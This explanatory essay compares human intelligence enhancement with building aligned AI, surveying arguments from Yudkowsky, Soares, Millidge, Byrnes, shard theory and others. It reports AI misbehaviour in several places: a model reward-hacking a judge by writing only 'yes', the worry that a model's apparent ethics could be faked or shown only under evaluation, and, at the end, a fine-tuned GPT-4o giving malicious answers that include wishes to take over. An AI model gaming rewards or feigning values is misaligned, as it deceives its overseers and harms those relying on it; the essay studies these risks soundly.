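# Analogies between human intelligence enhancement and the building of aligned AI systems

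## What is being compared, and what is the comparison used to argue?

Human intelligence enhancement is any method that raises a person's problem-solving ability well above what it would otherwise have been. Building AI systems is the other way to get minds more capable than anyone now alive. Researchers who worry about advanced AI compare the two to work out which kind of mind people could more safely depend on, if such minds are coming. Some conclude that enhanced humans would be far safer, because humans start out with human values. Others think humans are the harder case, since nobody can read, copy or reset a human brain.

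"Safer" here mostly means better aligned. An aligned mind or system reliably tries to do what the people it affects would consider good, and the alignment problem is how to produce one. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) calls an AI system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or all of humanity. That definition concerns behaviour, but the comparison with humans depends largely on motive, since an embezzler can behave impeccably for years before the theft. Conitzer uses "alignment" only for interventions that direct an AI to act in people's favour where it would not do so by default, and he expressly excludes brain emulation and cyborgs. In his usage, enhancing humans is an alternative to alignment. Only the first, broader definition lets us ask the same question about a person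 and a program.

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Burden et al. note that the philosopher Nick Bostrom deliberately kept his definition neutral about how such a mind is created, so a sufficiently enhanced human would qualify.

### How developers train an AI system

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. They start with a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. The weights are random at first, so the output is noise. To train a language model, developers feed in a passage of text, have the network assign probabilities to the next word, and compute a loss, a number that is larger when the network gave the right word a lower probability. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which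 is about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1 and about 1.6 for 0.2. The training program uses calculus to find which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, adjusts every weight slightly in that direction, and repeats the process over an enormous body of text.

The result is a model that can continue almost any kind of writing. Developers may then shape its behavior by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, some procedure gives each answer a score called a reward, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

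A reward is a measurable proxy for what the developers want, and a model can score well on it without doing what they want. In the comments on *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, jdp gives an example from his own work. He had one model judge texts by answering yes-or-no questions about them, and he rewarded a second model for getting a yes. The judge processed the text and its own verdict as one continuous passage, so the word "yes" in the text made a yes verdict more likely. The second model became slightly more agreeable, then began every sentence with an affirmation, and eventually wrote only "yes".

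Developers choose the data, the reward and the training procedure, and training then determines what the model cares about, if it cares about anything. jdp was commenting on a post by Nate Soares (So8res 2023), a researcher who has long warned about AI risk. In the post, Soares complains that most people in the field have given up trying to understand minds and simply train very large networks on very large amounts of data.

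### Ways to enhance a human being

Five routes account for most of the discussion.

- Embryo selection means choosing among embryos by polygenic score, a number that predicts a trait from many genetic variants with a small effect each; in the iterated form a laboratory repeats the choice over several generations.
- Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, or of the cells that give rise to it, so that every cell of the resulting person carries the change.
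- Adult gene editing would alter genetic variants in the brain cells of a grown person.
- Brain interfaces connect a brain to a computer, in the hope that the combination can think better than the brain alone.
- Whole-brain emulation would run a detailed simulation of a scanned human brain on a computer.

Embryo selection and germline editing produce a child whose character nobody knows yet, while adult gene editing and brain interfaces change an adult whose character other people have had decades to observe. Emulation has features of both sides of the comparison, because an emulated brain begins as a particular person but is software that its operators could copy or pause. *Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts emulations on the human side because its criterion is an architecture close to that of the human brain, whether or not the system is made of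 cells.

The writers also have very different amounts of enhancement in mind. In a November 2025 essay, Beren Millidge discusses people with IQs that might reach the 300s. IQ scales have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so this is more than thirteen standard deviations above the mean, and he warns that such extrapolations assume that the effects of genetic variants add up. He imagines millions of these people forming a successor species, with everyone else coming to depend on its decisions. Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky imagine a much smaller change. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe researchers "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann, working on one problem in a carefully designed institution. The two sides are therefore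 partly disagreeing about different people. Someone could believe that a team of slightly superhuman researchers would stay decent and still dread a new species with an IQ of 300.

### How the arguments by analogy work

No one has observed an enhanced human of either sort, or a superintelligent machine, so much of the reasoning goes by analogy. An argument from analogy takes a conclusion about a known case and applies it to a target case because the two share some feature. For example, if a drug lowers blood pressure in rats, and rats and people regulate blood pressure by similar means, then the drug will probably lower it in people. The inference can fail if the cases differ in a way that bears on the conclusion, for instance if the human liver destroys the drug within minutes. Pointing out just any difference isn't enough, since any two cases differ in endless ways.

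The case for enhanced humans is an argument from people today to enhanced people. Most people today are tolerably decent, and an enhanced person would have the same kind of brain, the same emotions and an upbringing among other humans, so they would probably be decent too. The inference fails if great intelligence itself changes what a person cares about, or if the methods that raise intelligence also disturb whatever makes people kind.

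One parity argument is that consistency requires trusting both enhanced humans and advanced AI systems, or neither. Both are highly intelligent and opaque, in that nobody can check how they will act by taking them apart and reasoning about the pieces. The argument alone is not a reason to choose trust over distrust, and people have used it to support each. Rejecting it requires identifying a relevant difference between the two, such as where their values come from or how far outsiders can look inside them.

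Millidge reasons from the easier case to the harder one. Developers can stop, copy, edit and test an AI system as often as they like. If they can't align a mind they control that much, he argues, they have no hope of aligning humans, over whom they have very little control. The weak point of any such argument is its assumption about which case is easier. Control makes a mind easier to align, but so does needing less correction, and those who favour enhancement think humans need less.

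Even the known case, humans, is open to dispute. Millidge writes that humans have selfish drives for power and status, and that power tends to corrupt them. The reply to his essay, *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, starts from the fact that people mostly consider it very bad to kill or rob one another. Both descriptions are true, so arguments from what humans are like can reach opposite conclusions, depending on which traits one expects to persist at higher intelligence.

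### The comparison since 1993

Early speculation about superhuman minds concentrated on machines. Burden et al. trace it to the statistician I. J. Good, who pointed out that a machine better than any human at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and could set off an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, also considered enhanced humans. He presented *Technological Singularity* at a symposium in March 1993, and a magazine published a slightly changed version that winter. Vinge expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and the abstract of the magazine version lists several ways this could happen. Two of them would enhance humans, either through computer interfaces so intimate that their users could reasonably be called superhumanly intelligent, or through biological improvement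 of the natural human intellect.

Intelligence amplification, as Vinge called the human route, already had a reputation for safety. He remarked elsewhere that many enthusiasts find it comforting because people who grow smarter along the way might find the change no harder to navigate than earlier technological revolutions. He also relayed the writer David Brin's idea that the computer would supply extra processing power while the organic part continued to supply the desires and goals. Keeping those desires and goals human is still the main reason people give for preferring enhancement.

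In 2000, Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to build safe advanced AI. The institute later shifted its focus to the dangers of building advanced AI. His 2008 chapter on AI and global risk discussed human enhancement alongside AI as a way to achieve greater intelligence.

Bostrom stated the idea most exactly in *Superintelligence* (2014). One of the ways he listed to give a superintelligence good motives was augmentation, which means starting with a mind whose motives are already acceptable and making it more intelligent. The appeal of this depends on his orthogonality thesis, which Burden et al. summarise as the conjecture that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal. If that is right, nobody can count on a mind becoming good as it becomes more intelligent, so it makes sense to start from one that is already good. Augmentation works only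 if the starting motives are acceptable and survive the increase in intelligence. It also requires an existing mind, which neither an AI system built from nothing nor, strictly speaking, an embryo provides. Adult gene editing, brain interfaces and emulation are therefore augmentation in Bostrom's sense, while embryo selection and germline editing create a new mind of a familiar kind. People who apply his reasoning to genetically selected children also assume that such a mind will develop familiar motives.

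In 2023 Yudkowsky publicly called for a halt to training larger AI systems and named human intelligence enhancement as the work that a saner world would take up in the meantime. He presented it as one of several long shots, and said only that it had some realistic chance of going right, whereas very smart AI had none. tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, understands Yudkowsky's main hope to be that much smarter people would solve the alignment problem. In October 2023 Soares published the post on AI as a science, and jdp replied with a parity argument that used the comparison against both men.

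In the supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that humans come "pre-aligned" in a way that AI systems do not, and that even the smartest humans have the same basic prosocial motives as everyone else. They think the remaining problems of trust are tractable if the people chosen for enhancement are already visibly altruistic, if their intelligence rises only slowly, and if they work in a well-designed institution with well-designed incentives. They concede that it is reasonable to worry about a power grab. They also insist that enhancement is not a plan for winning a race, because the enhanced researchers would need years or decades and the companies building frontier AI would have to stop first.

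Millidge's essay appeared on 30 November 2025. A writer who posts on the forum LessWrong as kh later replied with a note listing advantages of the human path. kh acknowledges that the AI path has advantages too, but defers discussing them.

### Four conclusions

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that enhanced humans are the safer choice. So does kh, whose main argument is that minds built much like ours will probably have values much like ours. Both use this conclusion to support stopping AI development, and kh writes in a footnote, "i think we should ban AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work). They also see dangers in enhancement. kh's note allows that both paths may be bad and says that parts of the human one would need careful regulation. *Biological superintelligence* makes the strongest claim, that enhanced humans and emulated brains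 would solve the alignment problem by avoiding it entirely, provided they arrive before AGI. tsvibt takes a similar position but addresses a different question, whether smarter humans would lower the risk from AI. Someone could agree with him and still think an enhanced person is no more trustworthy than a well-trained machine.

Millidge concludes that AI systems are safer than enhanced humans. He thinks people have far more access to an AI's workings, and far more control over how it develops, than they will have with any human, and he calls the alignment problem of an enhanced population deeper and more intractable. Still, he suspects that developers' control over today's AI systems is far from sufficient. He sees enhancement on the scale he imagines as a fallback to prepare for if AI progress stalls or regulation stifles it.

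jdp argues that Soares and Yudkowsky should distrust enhanced humans as much as they distrust AI, though he doesn't hold that position himself. He thinks the underlying question is how far anyone can trust a complex system that is hard to analyze part by part. If the answer is far less than a superintelligence would require, he argues, the same applies to enhanced and uploaded humans, so someone who fears machines smarter than people could not be comfortable with humans of IQ 300 who have ordinary status drives and animal instincts. He concludes that Soares should stop presenting himself as a supporter of human enhancement who objects to just one technology. jdp himself is more optimistic about neural networks, because he considers their internal representations fairly robust and their well-known glitches edge cases. Another commenter has since argued in the opposite direction, that assuming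 humans can become much more intelligent without going wrong makes it easier to believe the same of AI.

Matthew Barnett comes close to that position and trusts both roughly equally. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he supposes that genetically engineered humans would eventually surpass everyone else in intelligence, persuasion and deceit. He says it doesn't follow that they would try to overthrow the government. He expects both them and AI systems to work largely within existing institutions. He grants that the apparently ethical conduct of OpenAI's GPT-4 could conceivably be fake, and that the model might understand human morality without caring about it.

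## Do enhanced humans start out with good enough values?

The main argument for enhancement is that a somewhat smarter human would still be human, and most humans are fairly decent. For a single person, kh breaks this argument into roughly the following assumptions.

1. A mind's values vary fairly smoothly with its structure, so a small change in how the mind is built makes only a small change in what it values.
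2. People who grow up in today's societies have fairly good values.
3. Enhanced humans would be slightly modified people who grow up in slightly modified societies.
4. Therefore enhanced humans would have fairly good values too.

kh folds premise 3 into the conclusion, which speaks only of "somewhat modified" humans, but a lot depends on it. Researchers a step or two beyond Einstein might count as slightly modified people. Millidge's population with IQs in the 300s probably wouldn't.

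kh also gives the argument for humanity as a whole, treating it as one entity with values of its own. Someone could accept that version and still doubt the one about individuals. Humanity's conduct owes a good deal to courts, elections and nosy neighbours, and a lone person far more capable than everyone nearby might escape all of them.

kh argues that AI systems will differ from present people much more than enhanced humans will, and will develop in much stranger surroundings. kh expects this to hold whether the two are compared at the same date or at the same level of capability. The comparison by capability is the one that matters, because enhancement is slow and humans would look better at any given date simply because they had changed less.

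kh also compares the forming of values to archery. People drew the target of "right values" largely around the spot where the human arrows had already landed, so shooting similar arrows in a similar way is a decent strategy for hitting it again. That makes premise 2 less boastful than it sounds, because humans are being judged by human standards. It doesn't guarantee much about any one person, though, since individual arrows land a long way from the rest.

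### What "pre-aligned" means

Yudkowsky and Soares call humans "pre-aligned" in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, with modest enhancement in mind. They think AI systems differ enormously from people, both in their motives and in how well people can understand them, and that modestly smarter humans are unlikely to differ nearly as much. Their enhanced researchers would only have to become smart enough to work out how to build a superintelligence that is aligned and stays that way. They would not have to keep their minds intact while growing millions of times larger.

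On this view, a human alignment problem remains in a weak sense. Any large project has principal-agent problems, which arise when people act on behalf of others but have their own interests and know things the others don't. Yudkowsky and Soares say such problems matter far more in a group whose task is to create superintelligence. Their three conditions (visible altruism, slow enhancement and a well-designed institution) are meant to make these problems manageable.

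Visible altruism is a proxy for good values, and people can game it. Suppose 1,000 people apply, ten of them callous, and the assessors pass 90% of the decent applicants but only half of the callous ones. The callous share falls from 1% to just under 0.6%. If the callous applicants know what the assessors are looking for and pass as often as everyone else, the share stays at 1%. An interview would be easier to game than years of observation by people who didn't know they were assessing anyone.

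The altruism condition also suits adult gene editing better than embryo selection. With embryos, assessors could apply it only a couple of decades later, when choosing which enhanced adults to admit to the project, and the people they rejected would already be enhanced.

Slow enhancement gives colleagues time to notice that someone is changing, but this only helps if they can respond, for example by halting the treatment or taking away the person's authority. Whether they can depends largely on the institution, which Yudkowsky and Soares don't describe in any detail. They concede that the human problems wouldn't necessarily be easy to solve, but they expect solving them to be feasible under their three conditions, unlike safely growing a superintelligence nobody understands.

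### Replacing yourself with a more capable successor

kh supports the similarity argument with a thought experiment. You have to replace yourself with a more intelligent agent, and you can choose how to make it. It could be you after a linear algebra course, or after inventing some new methods in numerical linear algebra. It could be you after gene therapy that changes a single genetic variant to one that better supports learning. Or it could be a new mind that you create from scratch by some training procedure, perhaps with some of the culture you grew up in.

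kh thinks the new mind is a massively worse choice, at least until people understand minds much better than they do now, and finds it plausible that self-improvement remains better forever. Humanity then takes the place of "you". Enhancement resembles the course and the gene therapy, and building AI resembles creating the new mind.

Most people would probably take the course. But kh ranks the candidates by how good it is for the resulting agent to live its life, because you like who you are and shouldn't commit suicide. This ranking doesn't measure whether the successor would treat anyone else well. kh imagines enhanced humans who found their own state and then kill all other humans by polluting the world outside or levelling it for factories. kh says this would be very bad but would still be a human future, "and that's pretty important". For the question of whether enhanced humans would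 be safe to live alongside, the same outcome is a total failure.

A tyrant would also take the linear algebra course, for the same reason. Self-improvement tends to preserve whatever values a person starts with, so the thought experiment supports enhancement only if the starting values are good, which is premise 2.

The answer also depends on what counts as the same agent. kh acknowledges that people who think identity depends on a soul may not accept the example, though kh thinks they are mistaken. Embryo selection raises the difficulty even for people who don't hold that view.

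A child who grows from a selected embryo doesn't continue anyone's life, not even the parents', so kh can claim continuity only by treating humanity as the agent. One could then ask why an AI trained on human writing doesn't continue humanity too. kh grants that the shared culture is a real link, but answers that because the AI has different learning algorithms and a radically different upbringing, "it's still creating some totally new guy". How well this answer works depends on how much of a person's values come from the brain rather than from culture.

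The steps in the example are also tiny. A single genetic variant usually has a very small effect on intelligence, so the gene therapy would make the person barely smarter. Great enhancement would take a long series of such steps, and small changes can add up to a large one. For example, English changed slowly enough that parents and children understood each other in every generation, but few English speakers today can read *Beowulf* in the original Old English.

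### Do similar minds have similar values?

One can write the smoothness premise as an inequality. If the structures of two minds are a distance d apart, their values differ by at most L × d, where L measures how steeply values change with structure. Smoothness requires only that some such L exists, but to be reassured about enhanced humans, one also needs L × d to be smaller than the difference in values that people could accept. kh gives no estimate of L, and there is no agreed way to measure d.

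Psychopathy suggests that L is large in at least some directions. A psychopath is, roughly, a person with little empathy or remorse. On any measure of structure that places AI systems far from humans, a psychopath and his kind-hearted brother are close together, but their values differ in the respect that matters here.

This doesn't refute the premise. Any two unrelated people differ at millions of places in their DNA and had different childhoods, yet only a small minority are psychopaths. So most ordinary differences between people must leave basic decency intact. A more defensible premise is that values are stable under most small changes, which supports the weaker conclusion that most slightly enhanced humans would have fairly good values.

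Evidence from ordinary differences between people may not carry over to enhanced humans. A laboratory that selects for intelligence shifts many genetic variants in one direction at once. If some of them also affect empathy, the small effects could add up instead of cancelling out, and only genetic research can settle whether they do. The evidence also covers only the existing range of intelligence. Upbringing is a further worry, because a six-year-old who can out-argue every adult at home grows up in somewhat different conditions from those that made other people decent.

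### Is "fairly good" enough for someone with much more power?

*Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* supports premise 2 mainly with familiar facts. Most people would not kill another person in normal circumstances, and most think it very bad to take so much from someone that they can no longer live an alright life. kh adds that particular episodes in human evolution made people nicer to unrelated strangers. kh also thinks some people are probably committed enough to humanity to stay nice even after becoming vastly more capable, but doesn't say how anyone would identify them.

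"Normal circumstances" are ones in which people have roughly similar power and have to answer to each other. Millidge thinks that what we know about humans outside such circumstances is alarming, and he gives three facts:

- Humans have selfish drives for self-preservation, power, pleasure and status, which often conflict with the general good.
- Clever sociopaths, and ordinary people in some situations, can scheme, carry out coups, and behave well under evaluation only because it pays. Nobody can routinely read their thoughts to catch them.
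- Individual people's values are fragile, and great power or wealth tends to corrupt them over time.

The selfish drives are compatible with everything kh says about decency, since the same people have both. The disagreement is about what keeps the drives in check. Issawiki's *Human safety problem* page records one commenter's pessimistic view that human friendliness is largely a means of cooperating with people of similar power, and often breaks down when someone acquires a lot of power. If so, the good behaviour of ordinary people is poor evidence about how enhanced people would behave, because it comes from situations where behaving well was in people's own interest. It is much better evidence if conscience is mainly what restrains people.

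How people treat those who cannot retaliate is a fairer test of their values, and the results are mixed. People give money to strangers they will never meet, but they also run factory farms. kh could reply that unenhanced humans resemble enhanced humans much more than chickens resemble farmers. kh argues that empathy and golden-rule reasoning come more naturally towards similar beings. That reply is reasonable for modest enhancement but gets weaker as the gap between enhanced and unenhanced humans widens.

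History has many corrupt rulers, but rulers are not a random sample of people. Many who gained absolute power had wanted it badly and were ruthless in getting it. Choosing altruistic candidates for enhancement would guard against this selection effect, but it would help much less if power corrupts even people who start out altruistic.

High intelligence also doesn't automatically bring power. A brilliant researcher with a boss and a limited budget has far less freedom than a dictator, which is one reason to worry less about the team that Yudkowsky and Soares propose. But the team's job is to work out how to build a superintelligence, and whoever controlled it could have more power than any dictator in history. The temptation to seize that power would be greatest at the end of the project, when a betrayal would do the most damage.

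People with decent values can also do great harm without noticing. kh points out in a footnote that people and institutions don't treat slightly shortening many lives as a kind of killing. A pollutant that shortened eight billion people's lives by one day each would take away about 22 million years of life, or some 270,000 lifetimes of eighty years. kh thinks this failure is largely due to a lack of understanding. If so, more intelligence should help, but it would have to help quickly, since more capable people can also act on a larger scale.

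### Human values outside familiar conditions

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, thinks researchers shouldn't start by assuming that humans are safe. He argues that many AI safety problems have counterparts in people. One is distributional shift, in which a system trained in one environment behaves badly in another. Issawiki's example is a cleaning robot trained in a factory that may act dangerously in an office. Human values likewise took shape in a narrow range of conditions, and Dai sees no reason to expect them to give sensible answers far outside it. He compares a human to a badly designed AI that has passed its safety tests only on a very narrow range of inputs and isn't sure what its ultimate values are. If he is right that humans are unsure of their ultimate values, that also weakens premise 1, which assumes that a mind has definite values to preserve.

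One of his examples is a computer game in which creatures who seem to be sentient have accidentally evolved. May the player switch it off? Does it matter if the player saves the game first but never means to resume it, or if identical creatures are living in other copies of the game? Always leaving the game running isn't a safe default, because it might waste resources that could do more good. Hardly anyone has trustworthy instincts about such questions, and much more capable people would face many of them, with the power to act on their answers.

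Dai's main concern was that helpful AI systems might overwhelm the people they serve. They could give people new powers faster than their moral development can keep up, offer them pleasures far harder to resist than today's addictive games, or produce moral arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong. Enhanced people could do much of this to themselves, but a perfectly obedient AI would do it to people who aren't enhanced at all. So Dai's argument is a reason not to be complacent about humans, but it doesn't show that the AI route is safer.

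Instinct and reasoning give people some protection against each other's errors. Gut feeling can stop someone whose theory of society calls for mass killing, and careful reasoning can correct a gut feeling. Dai accepts this, but both can be wrong in the same direction, and one can be so confident that it overrides the other. It isn't obvious whether greater intelligence would strengthen or weaken these checks. In the discussion under *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, one participant recalled a paper finding that people with higher IQs are better at clinging to false views, but later withdrew the point because the result had not replicated.

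More recently, Dai has written that the vast majority of people lack the raw cognitive capacity and the philosophical tradition to reflect on their values in a positive way. Enhancement could supply the capacity but not the tradition. *The Long (Self-)Correction* also lists human flaws that seem hard to fix even with intelligence enhancement. It expresses the hope that humanity has somehow made progress on them over a very long time, and could continue if nobody gains the power to derail the process permanently.

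None of this seems to have made Dai prefer AI systems to enhanced humans. When another forum user described Dai's plan A as a pause in AI development plus human intelligence enhancement, Dai answered the rest of the question without disputing that description.

### Can the decent majority contain the rest?

Defenders of enhancement don't need every enhanced person to be good. One commenter on kh's note says it would be fine if 1% of enhanced people were psychopaths, though 10% would be "a bit high", because the others could deal with them. The commenter adds that human psychopaths would also want the AI alignment problem solved, so they would have a reason to cooperate. Neither percentage is an estimate. Millidge also uses 10%, and asks what anyone would do with that many sociopaths of IQ 300 who were plotting to take over. He sees executing them, imprisoning them for life or brainwashing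 them as steps towards dystopia.

The arithmetic supports the commenter as long as the faults are independent. In a team of ten, each with a 10% chance of being a psychopath, the chance that psychopaths form a majority is about 1 in 7,000. But if the enhancement procedure has a 10% chance of making everyone callous, the chance of a callous majority is 10%. The same commenter would happily hand over the future to about ten clones of himself, enhanced by two to four standard deviations, and would edit different variants in each clone so that they didn't all go wrong in the same way. That deals with faults in the editing, but the clones would still share whatever is wrong with him. The problem is worse with AI systems, because exact copies share every fault.

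Independence isn't enough either, because the majority still has to identify the bad actors, and do so in time. Millidge argues that capable schemers may be hard to identify. A society can catch a clever embezzler years later and recover, but it may not survive one person releasing an engineered plague. Containment works for harms that people can notice and reverse, and greater intelligence probably lets a single person cause more harms that can't be noticed in time or reversed.

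Another participant worried that organisations might promote psychopaths to the top, where a small minority can do disproportionate harm. The reply was that this already happens, and that having many more very smart people would probably help solve it in the long run. kh agrees that people pursuing human enhancement would have to deal with this problem.

Containment works least well against faults that nearly everyone shares. Psychopaths are a minority, but most people have the drives for power and status that Millidge describes, and most are indifferent to distant or diffuse harm. If enhanced people were kind to each other but careless of everyone else, the majority would have no reason to step in. kh answers that laws enhanced people want for themselves would also give ordinary people some protection. For example, a law that stops swindlers from manipulating the parents of a genetically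 selected genius out of their property would naturally protect the Amish too.

A smooth range of abilities would also help, because each person would then have near-equals able to monitor them. One defender of genetic enhancement in the same discussion expects such a range, because parents would adopt the technology gradually and want different amounts of it, and chance and upbringing would make the results vary further.

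All this describes a large and varied population, spread over many families and countries. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind a team of enhanced researchers, possibly a large one, working in a well-designed institution on the most consequential technology there is. Such a team is easier to select and supervise than a whole population, but its members may all have passed the same screening and share whatever faults it missed. Containment would help much only if the institution had capable people outside the team who could inspect its work and stop it.

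## Do human values need a human brain, or can a machine learn them?

Millidge thinks enhancing humans could be a better strategy than aligning AI only if human values can't exist outside a biological human, or if humans have some direct access to those values that training data can't convey. He rejects both ideas, arguing that the morals people most want to give AI are mainly cultural and that people pass them on in words.

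Millidge accepts that human values come partly from inborn drives. But many of those drives are selfish, and societies need cooperation to hold together, so they developed norms of selflessness that often oppose what individuals want. Most people learn these norms from others and wouldn't arrive at them in a state of nature. People who want an AI to have "human values" usually mean the norms they profess and try to live up to, rather than the urges they try to resist. Human writing is full of such norms, so a system that learns from it can learn them too. Millidge points out that language models already have a strong grasp of contemporary morality and can apply it to somewhat unfamiliar cases.

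But Barnett grants that a model might understand morality without caring about it. Millidge notes that a schoolboy who recognises propaganda can memorise it for the exam and believe the opposite, whereas a network that learns by imitating text can't, though he concedes that one trained by reinforcement learning might be able to. Still, a network that can't resist its training learns only what it is trained to do, and predicting what a kind person would write next isn't obviously the same as being kind.

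### Inborn social drives

Steven Byrnes studies how to align a hypothetical AI that works on the same principles as the human brain. He traces human decency to the brain's reward function, meaning the inborn rules by which it treats some events as good and others as bad, such as eating when hungry. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he describes four social rewards, which he presents as a hypothesis about the brain:

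- Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering.
- Approval Reward works the same way when the friend is thinking about you. It makes people want their friends and idols to like them, and it grows into pride and a strong self-image.
- Schadenfreude Reward reverses sympathy for enemies, so that their suffering feels good.
- Provocation Reward reverses approval for enemies, so that people want to pick fights with them.

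Sympathy alone would be dangerous in a very capable mind. An AI that wanted only for people to feel pleasure might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward works against this in humans by making them take pride in being honest and respecting what others want. He expects a brain-like AI without any such drives to be a "ruthless sociopath" that lies and cheats whenever doing so raises its reward.

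Byrnes thinks an inborn drive makes you care whether your friends admire you, but culture largely determines which conduct they admire. He doesn't think values require living tissue, since programmers could in principle write similar drives into an AI's source code. They could also leave out Schadenfreude and Provocation, which an enhanced human would presumably still have.

Byrnes warns against copying human social drives unchanged. They operate in a human body that grows up at human speed among other humans. The brain also seems to use cues such as faces, voices and soft touch to decide what deserves sympathy. A machine with the wrong cues might care as little about people as people care about bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes is writing about brain-like AI, so his argument doesn't settle whether a language model, which learns much by imitation, also needs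 social drives.

### The actress and the drunks

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss language models in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, another page of their book's online supplement. They imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict each individual drunk in a particular bar. She may become very good at acting drunk without becoming drunk herself. Being drunk might make her confuse one drunk with another, which would make her predictions worse. So someone who kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions would keep her sober. They argue that, likewise, a model that predicts many different writers needn't become much like any of them.

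People often predict each other by sharing a feeling. To guess what an angry friend will do, you let yourself get a little angry and see what you feel like doing. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this shortcut works because you and your friend have the same basic brain structure, which a language model lacks. They think that even a model trained only on humanity's kindest utterances would just imitate kindness. They don't rule out machines with human-like mental states, but say anyone who expects today's methods to produce them needs a further argument.

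The analogy works better for drunkenness than for kindness. Training would remove drunkenness because it would make the actress worse at predicting people. Kindness wouldn't hurt her predictions, so training wouldn't remove it, but it isn't clear that training would create it either.

The actress also had a personality and a life outside the bar before she learned to imitate anyone. A language model starts as random numbers, so any motives it has must come from training, just as its imitations do. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need a reason to expect that the model will develop goals of its own, separate from those of the people it imitates. Learning to predict text doesn't obviously produce such goals, but later training that rewards a model for succeeding at long and difficult tasks is a more plausible source of them.

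### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner take a position between Millidge's and Byrnes's. They agree that human values begin with inborn rewards, but they think these rewards are simple and that values form mostly through learning. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, describes a value as an influence on decisions that becomes active in particular contexts. Pope and Turner call this influence a shard.

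The summary uses friendship as an example. You tell a joke, your friend smiles, and the smile activates your brain's reward centre. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke, so similar thoughts come more readily the next time you could see your friend. After many such events, you develop a general tendency to seek out and please your friends, even though no gene specified friendship as a goal.

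In Pope's *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), a taste for ice cream arises in the same way. Ancestors who ate more sugar and fat tended to have more children, so evolution favoured brains that reward eating sugar and fat. Modern people get that reward from ice cream and learn to want more of it. Yudkowsky uses the example to show that optimising for one thing can produce a creature that wants another. Pope answers that evolution could adjust only the reward circuits and the learning process, whereas AI training adjusts the decision-making network directly. He advises developers not to reward an AI for bad actions. He admits this isn't easy, since they often use learned reward functions without knowing exactly what those functions reward.

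If he is right, the way children acquire values is evidence about how to train AI. Pope thinks the two processes are alike because both the brain and leading AI systems learn mostly by prediction, with a relatively small amount of reinforcement. He also thinks that what a mind learns from matters more than the details of how it learns, and AI systems learn mostly from human text. As evidence that similar training processes produce similar results, he cites an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million adjustable numbers by varying only 40. This supports the claim that two networks with similar training will resemble each other, but it is much weaker evidence that either will resemble a person, who had a body and a childhood and read a tiny fraction as much.

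The strongest objection to shard theory comes from behaviour genetics. If everyone had the same simple rewards, people with the same upbringing should end up with much the same values. But many values are partly heritable, meaning genetic differences account for some of the differences between people. Researchers usually test this by comparing twins. Identical twins share nearly all their DNA, and fraternal twins share about half of the DNA that varies between people, so if identical twins are more alike in some value, genes probably contribute to it. Critics say shard theory comes too close to treating a newborn as a blank slate.

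Pope and Turner could answer that genes set the strength of the rewards. A child whose brain responds strongly to smiles would learn a stronger attachment from the same jokes. That would fit the evidence but make the inborn part less simple. The friendship example already assumes a brain that recognises a friend's smile and treats it as good, which is close to what Byrnes calls Sympathy Reward. If inherited differences in such circuits lead to different adult values, developers can't expect any simple reward whatsoever to turn human experience into human values. They would have to choose the right rewards, which is the problem Byrnes is working on.

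### Psychopaths and cruel societies

Some psychopaths grow up in loving families, go to the same schools as everyone else and hear the same stories about right and wrong. They learn the norms well enough to convince a parole board that they have reformed, but they still don't care about them, while their siblings usually do. This supports Byrnes, because it shows that, at least in humans, exposure to a decent culture isn't enough to produce decency. Millidge's thesis must therefore be incomplete.

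However, besides lacking sympathy, a psychopath wants money, status and excitement, and has little to restrain those desires. A language model without sympathy might not have those desires. Psychopaths therefore show that moral knowledge alone doesn't restrain ordinary selfish drives, but not what it would do in a mind without them. Developers can't assume that a model lacks such drives, because reinforcement learning might give it something like ambition.

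The behavior of ordinary people in cruel societies supports Millidge's view. Roman crowds watched men kill each other for entertainment, and slaveholders who loved their own children sold other people's. We have no reason to think their brains differed much from ours, but they grew up among people who taught and admired different things. So inborn drives don't settle what a person will consider right. The conviction that slavery is wrong, which nearly everyone would want a powerful mind to have, spread through argument and example.

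Byrnes can explain these people too. He argues that people constantly decide, without noticing, whether to empathise with someone or shut them out, and that the decision depends substantially on which feels better. A slaveholder would have found it much more comfortable to shut out his slaves. Approval Reward could make this worse, since a child whose idols are cruel can learn to take pride in cruelty. But this explanation relies on culture as much as Millidge's does.

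Shard theory can easily account for both cases, because the psychopath had different rewards and the slaveholder had different experiences. This is only weak support for the theory, since differences in rewards and experiences could account for almost anyone's values.

Both the brain and the upbringing matter for an enhanced child. Cruel societies are a reason to worry about an AI's training data, because human writing records the values of slaveholders as well as abolitionists.

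### Training a model on one kind of bad behaviour

Experiments show that language models can easily pick up the wrong values. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, it gave malicious answers, which in experiments of this kind include wishes to harm humans or take over the world. They called this emergent misalignment because the training examples contained no answers like these.

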